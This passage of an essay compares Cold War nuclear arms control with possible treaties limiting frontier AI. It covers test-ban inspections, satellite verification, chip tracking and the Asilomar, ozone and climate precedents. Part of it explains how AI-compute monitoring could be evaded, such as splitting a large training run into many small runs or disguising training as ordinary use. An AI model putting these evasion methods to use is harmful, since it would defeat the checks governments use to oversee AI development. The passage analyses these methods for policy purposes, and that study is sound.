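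That reading fits the large summits well but relations between Washington and Beijing less well, because the two governments had almost no regular contact on AI safety in 2023 and have now at least promised some. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, a modest bilateral channel could matter more than a declaration with ninety signatures.

Seventeen years passed between the Baruch Plan and the nuclear test ban, and most of the talks in between failed. By that standard, three years without a limit on AI is not unusual, but Amodei and Christiano expect the most dangerous period to come within months or a few years, so governments may have less time to reach an agreement.

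The comparison with 1963 is weakest on concrete proposals. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum, the Soviets had already held a Western draft of a partial test ban for ten months. The American and Chinese governments have promised to discuss risks, testing and incidents, but neither has published a draft limit on frontier AI for the other to consider.

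## What besides fear did nuclear limits need, and does AI have it?

American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war for most of the Cold War, but they agreed to limits only in certain years and only on certain activities. The fear has also outlasted some of the limits. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Something besides fear must help explain when limits appear and what they cover.

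Scholars have looked in several places for what nuclear limits needed besides fear. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups, on the early years of a technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. A popular proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, but most of the works that examine it express doubt that the model would transfer. Scholars also have only one nuclear history to learn from, so they can't test how the Cold War would have gone without satellites or with private bomb makers. The best available tests compare nuclear agreements with one another, and nuclear weapons with other dangers.

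### A danger people had seen

By 1963 people knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city, and the tests were also causing harm. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. The American Atomic Energy Commission denied that fallout damaged health while its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. A much later government study tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American deaths.

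However, nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers, and the 1963 treaty dealt only with fallout. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) argues that the treaty's success unexpectedly weakened public pressure for further limits once the visible explosions stopped.

AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, since the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or clear experimental evidence could quickly lead rivals to cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis did (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Without any of these, the first limits on AI will probably cover harms that have already happened, such as unauthorised hacking. If better containment then stops the embarrassing break-ins, pressure for limits could fade while the models become more capable.

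### Who owns the technology

In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) finds both "transferable lessons" and "false equivalence" in the nuclear case. He thinks ownership is one of the real differences. Governments built and closely guarded nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and the American armed forces depend on those companies. AI experts are also closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

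But Kennedy still faced resistance to the test ban treaty, even though the state owned the weapons. In April 1963 his Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could stay ahead only by testing energetically "in all environments." According to Kimball and Boese, he won their support for the treaty by promising vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. A president who wanted to limit AI would have to bargain with companies and investors instead, and would have legal power over them, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

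Private ownership may matter more because it leaves governments ignorant of what AI can do. Kennedy's officials knew what American bombs could do because the government had made them. The American centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) says this is less than one senior researcher at a top laboratory earns. A government could overcome this serious obstacle with money and a legal right of access.

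### How many have to agree

Three countries negotiated the test ban. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the treaty still greatly reduced fallout because the three biggest testers complied. At first glance, AI also involves only a few parties. Ferguson counts two superpowers and about five companies in the race, though there may be as few as two companies or as many as a dozen.

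Holdouts would matter more with AI, because a developer that publishes a powerful model gives it to everyone, whereas a Chinese atmospheric test did not give anyone else a bomb. McNamara expects many AI technologies to be easy to copy once someone has paid to invent them. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. A handful of developers could therefore agree on a short slowdown largely on their own, but a lasting ban would need many more participants.

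### Parity, and the case for détente

The superpowers banned atmospheric tests in 1963 even though the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. They limited the arsenals themselves only after the gap had closed. By 1972, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles, while the United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to each missile.

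The United States leads in AI, and Anthropic has urged it to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by keeping advanced chips from China. If a speed limit were agreed with that lead in place, China could see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. One of the studies Hatz reviews draws this lesson, warning that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that China's weakness should make an agreement easier. He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China needs them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American cyberattack. He fears that without an agreement, Beijing might try to take control of Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all the most advanced chips. He proposes a détente based on AI arms control. The two powers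 would stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and AI companies would agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

A weaker country does have more to gain from a limit, but it also has more reason to keep inspectors out. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Ferguson's proposal for the companies also has a gap, because they could stop releasing models and still use them internally to build better ones. His plan to stop the spread of models is more promising, since unequal countries can still want to keep the same models away from criminals. Parity seems important for a cap on frontier AI but much less important for an agreement to stop the spread.

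### What restraint would cost

Atmospheric nuclear tests earned no money, and countries that stopped them could keep developing weapons through underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also allowed its members to build nuclear power stations. Countries that accepted these limits therefore gave up some military freedom but lost almost no income.

The same AI model is often both a commercial product and a danger. A model that helps a bank find and repair flaws in its software could also help a thief find them. Investors are paying for data centres because they expect much better models, and a government that slowed development would give up growth and tax revenue as well as military advantage. This is probably the largest difference so far, but it matters less for some limits than for others. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, for example, would cost legitimate businesses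 almost nothing.

### Why the test ban stopped at the ground

Both superpowers said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 the experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit. New American data then suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The data were misleading, according to the National Security Archive, but they made agreement more difficult.

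The argument was mainly over how many visits each country would allow per year. The standard American figure was 20, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among them and inspectors had chosen sites at random, 20 visits would have had a 68% chance of catching at least one test, eight visits 35%, and three visits 14%. In practice, inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites. Even a modest chance of exposure might have deterred a government that had much to lose from being caught.

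The Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev offered two or three again in December 1962, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, which was already down from the earlier American request for 12 to 20. Dean reported, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, that it was his Soviet counterpart who had asked about two or three. The Americans came down to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

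Kennedy's letter also shows how little authority the "black box" idea from Pugwash had. Khrushchev had described it as a British proposal that the United States accepted. Kennedy answered that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, that the American scientists who signed it spoke only for themselves, and that none of them was a seismologist. He was still interested in automatic stations, but wanted them in the areas with the most earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them, but this did not settle the number of inspections.

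Khrushchev objected to the visits themselves. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador in Moscow reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. He had some reason for suspicion, because Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed leaving underground tests out of the treaty. When the Western negotiators arrived in Moscow, he refused even one inspection and compared their assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon.

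The narrower treaty covered only explosions in the air, in space or under water because each side could detect those without entering the other's territory, so it needed no inspectors. The two governments were less strict about enforcing it. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty prohibited, and both governments avoided public accusations over possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

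### What satellites could count

Satellites later allowed the superpowers to check limits on missiles without admitting each other's inspectors. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how American CORONA satellites photographed large areas of the Soviet Union from August 1960. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites took more detailed pictures of particular sites. By 1968, American analysts were confident enough to state that the Soviet Union had not started any new long-range missile complexes in the past year.

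In 1972, alongside the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles, usually called SALT I. They promised not to build new silos for long-range missiles and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. According to the text published by NTI, each side would use its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, to check the other's compliance, and would not interfere with the other side's means.

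Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. American officials considered a ban on testing missiles that released several warheads, but American spy satellites also released several objects, their film capsules. In 1969 Colonel Lew Allen, of the office that ran the satellites, reported that no visible feature was distinctive enough to tell the two apart. Officials also worried that a ban would bind only the United States, because Congress would not pay for secret tests. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted more to the missiles they were allowed to keep.

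Inspectors first gained access to missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, and that nobody has an equivalent for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm. But developers need machines, buildings, electricity and staff, and inspectors could check some of these.

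| Possible subject of a limit | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Production, exports and large stocks | Smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Location, electricity use and heat | What the computers are doing |
| Large training runs | Cloud records and patterns of activity, if the operator cooperates | Runs split between sites or disguised as ordinary use |
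| Dangerous capabilities | Test results, if inspectors can use the model | Abilities that the tests do not bring out |
| Research | Staff interviews and whistleblowers' reports | New methods that only a few people know |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI through its hardware. Inspectors could already use cloud billing records, electricity meters and site visits. The methods a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, are the least developed. The paper cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. That would be too late if Amodei and Christiano are right about the timing.

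Software can recognise AI training in a data centre with 95% accuracy, but researchers have shown this only with operators who were not trying to hide anything. A country that wanted to cheat could split a large training run into smaller ones that escape notice. Ansari gives the example of splitting a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations into 58 runs of 10²². *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that governments could also make it harder to distinguish training a model from running it for users.

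Baker and colleagues are more optimistic because they would combine six largely independent checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The technical checks need much more research before they could resist a determined cheat, but the human ones could begin with little preparation. Hundreds of people might know about an illegal project, and any one of them could report it. These checks apply to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and smaller ones could escape detection.

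*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes a blunter solution. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would then only need to confirm that the chips stayed off, which is far easier, but the treaty's commercial cost would be much higher.

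Khrushchev's objection to inspections would also apply to AI. An inspector with full access to a data centre might steal the model inside it, so Baker and colleagues insist on methods that protect secrets. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any remote off-switch that the United States could control.

Negotiators could follow the 1963 test ban and limit only what they can check, which for AI would mean the largest training runs. Research, later stages of training and the use of models inside companies would remain unrestricted, as underground tests did. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's November delay achieved little, which suggests that such a treaty might do little too. Amodei wants a waiting period before a company uses a new model for research, which would address the danger more directly. It would also be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to know what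 the model was doing on computers that also serve customers.

### Chips and uranium

Supporters of hardware controls answer much of this by comparing chips to nuclear material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. A frontier model needs a huge number of advanced chips, and in 2023 only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel could make the most advanced kinds. McNamara thinks governments could track chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium. If they did, they could learn, without reading any code, who was able to build a frontier model.

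Hatz reports that some advocates of the comparison concede two weaknesses in it: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained model has no nuclear parallel because anyone who obtains it can copy it. Each new bomb needs more uranium, but a model can be copied worldwide after one training run.

Physics also sets a minimum amount of nuclear material for a bomb, but the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but if the method scales up, inspectors could no longer rely on finding one enormous building. China is also investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari concludes that the opportunity to build controls into chips is narrowing.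 Chips are probably the best thing to count for the next few years, but a treaty that relied on them alone would weaken over time.

### Three other alarms

Scientists have warned about other technologies, with very different results. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments that they feared might create dangerous microbes. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

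Nobody had been hurt when the scientists paused their work, so people can hold back without first seeing a disaster. But the pause delayed their work by only months, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly any companies were selling products made with the technique. They could also switch to weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Rivalry between states was harder to overcome. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme, in breach of a 1972 treaty that had no inspections.

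Protection of the ozone layer is a better example of fear leading to binding law. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later strengthened it into a ban. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

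Haas counted the ozone scientists as an epistemic community, and without them nobody would have had a reason to act. Low cost helps explain why governments acted so soon. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, which were a minor part of their business. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

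Climate change has alarmed scientists at least as much, and heads of government have repeated their warnings for more than three decades. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, richer countries accepted binding caps on their emissions, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

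Scientists were alarmed about both ozone and the climate, so the cost of acting and the availability of substitutes explain much of why countries have made less progress on climate change. Fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, and for a long time the alternatives were expensive. Countries have made the most progress in generating electricity, where wind and solar power became cheap. Poor verification is not the main reason for the slower progress, because governments can estimate a country's emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns.

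AI has few producers, as in the ozone case, but is important to the economy, as in the climate case. A cap on new frontier models would leave customers with a partial substitute, since existing models would stay in use and could do a great deal of useful work. The companies would find it a poor substitute because they are racing for the next models' capabilities.
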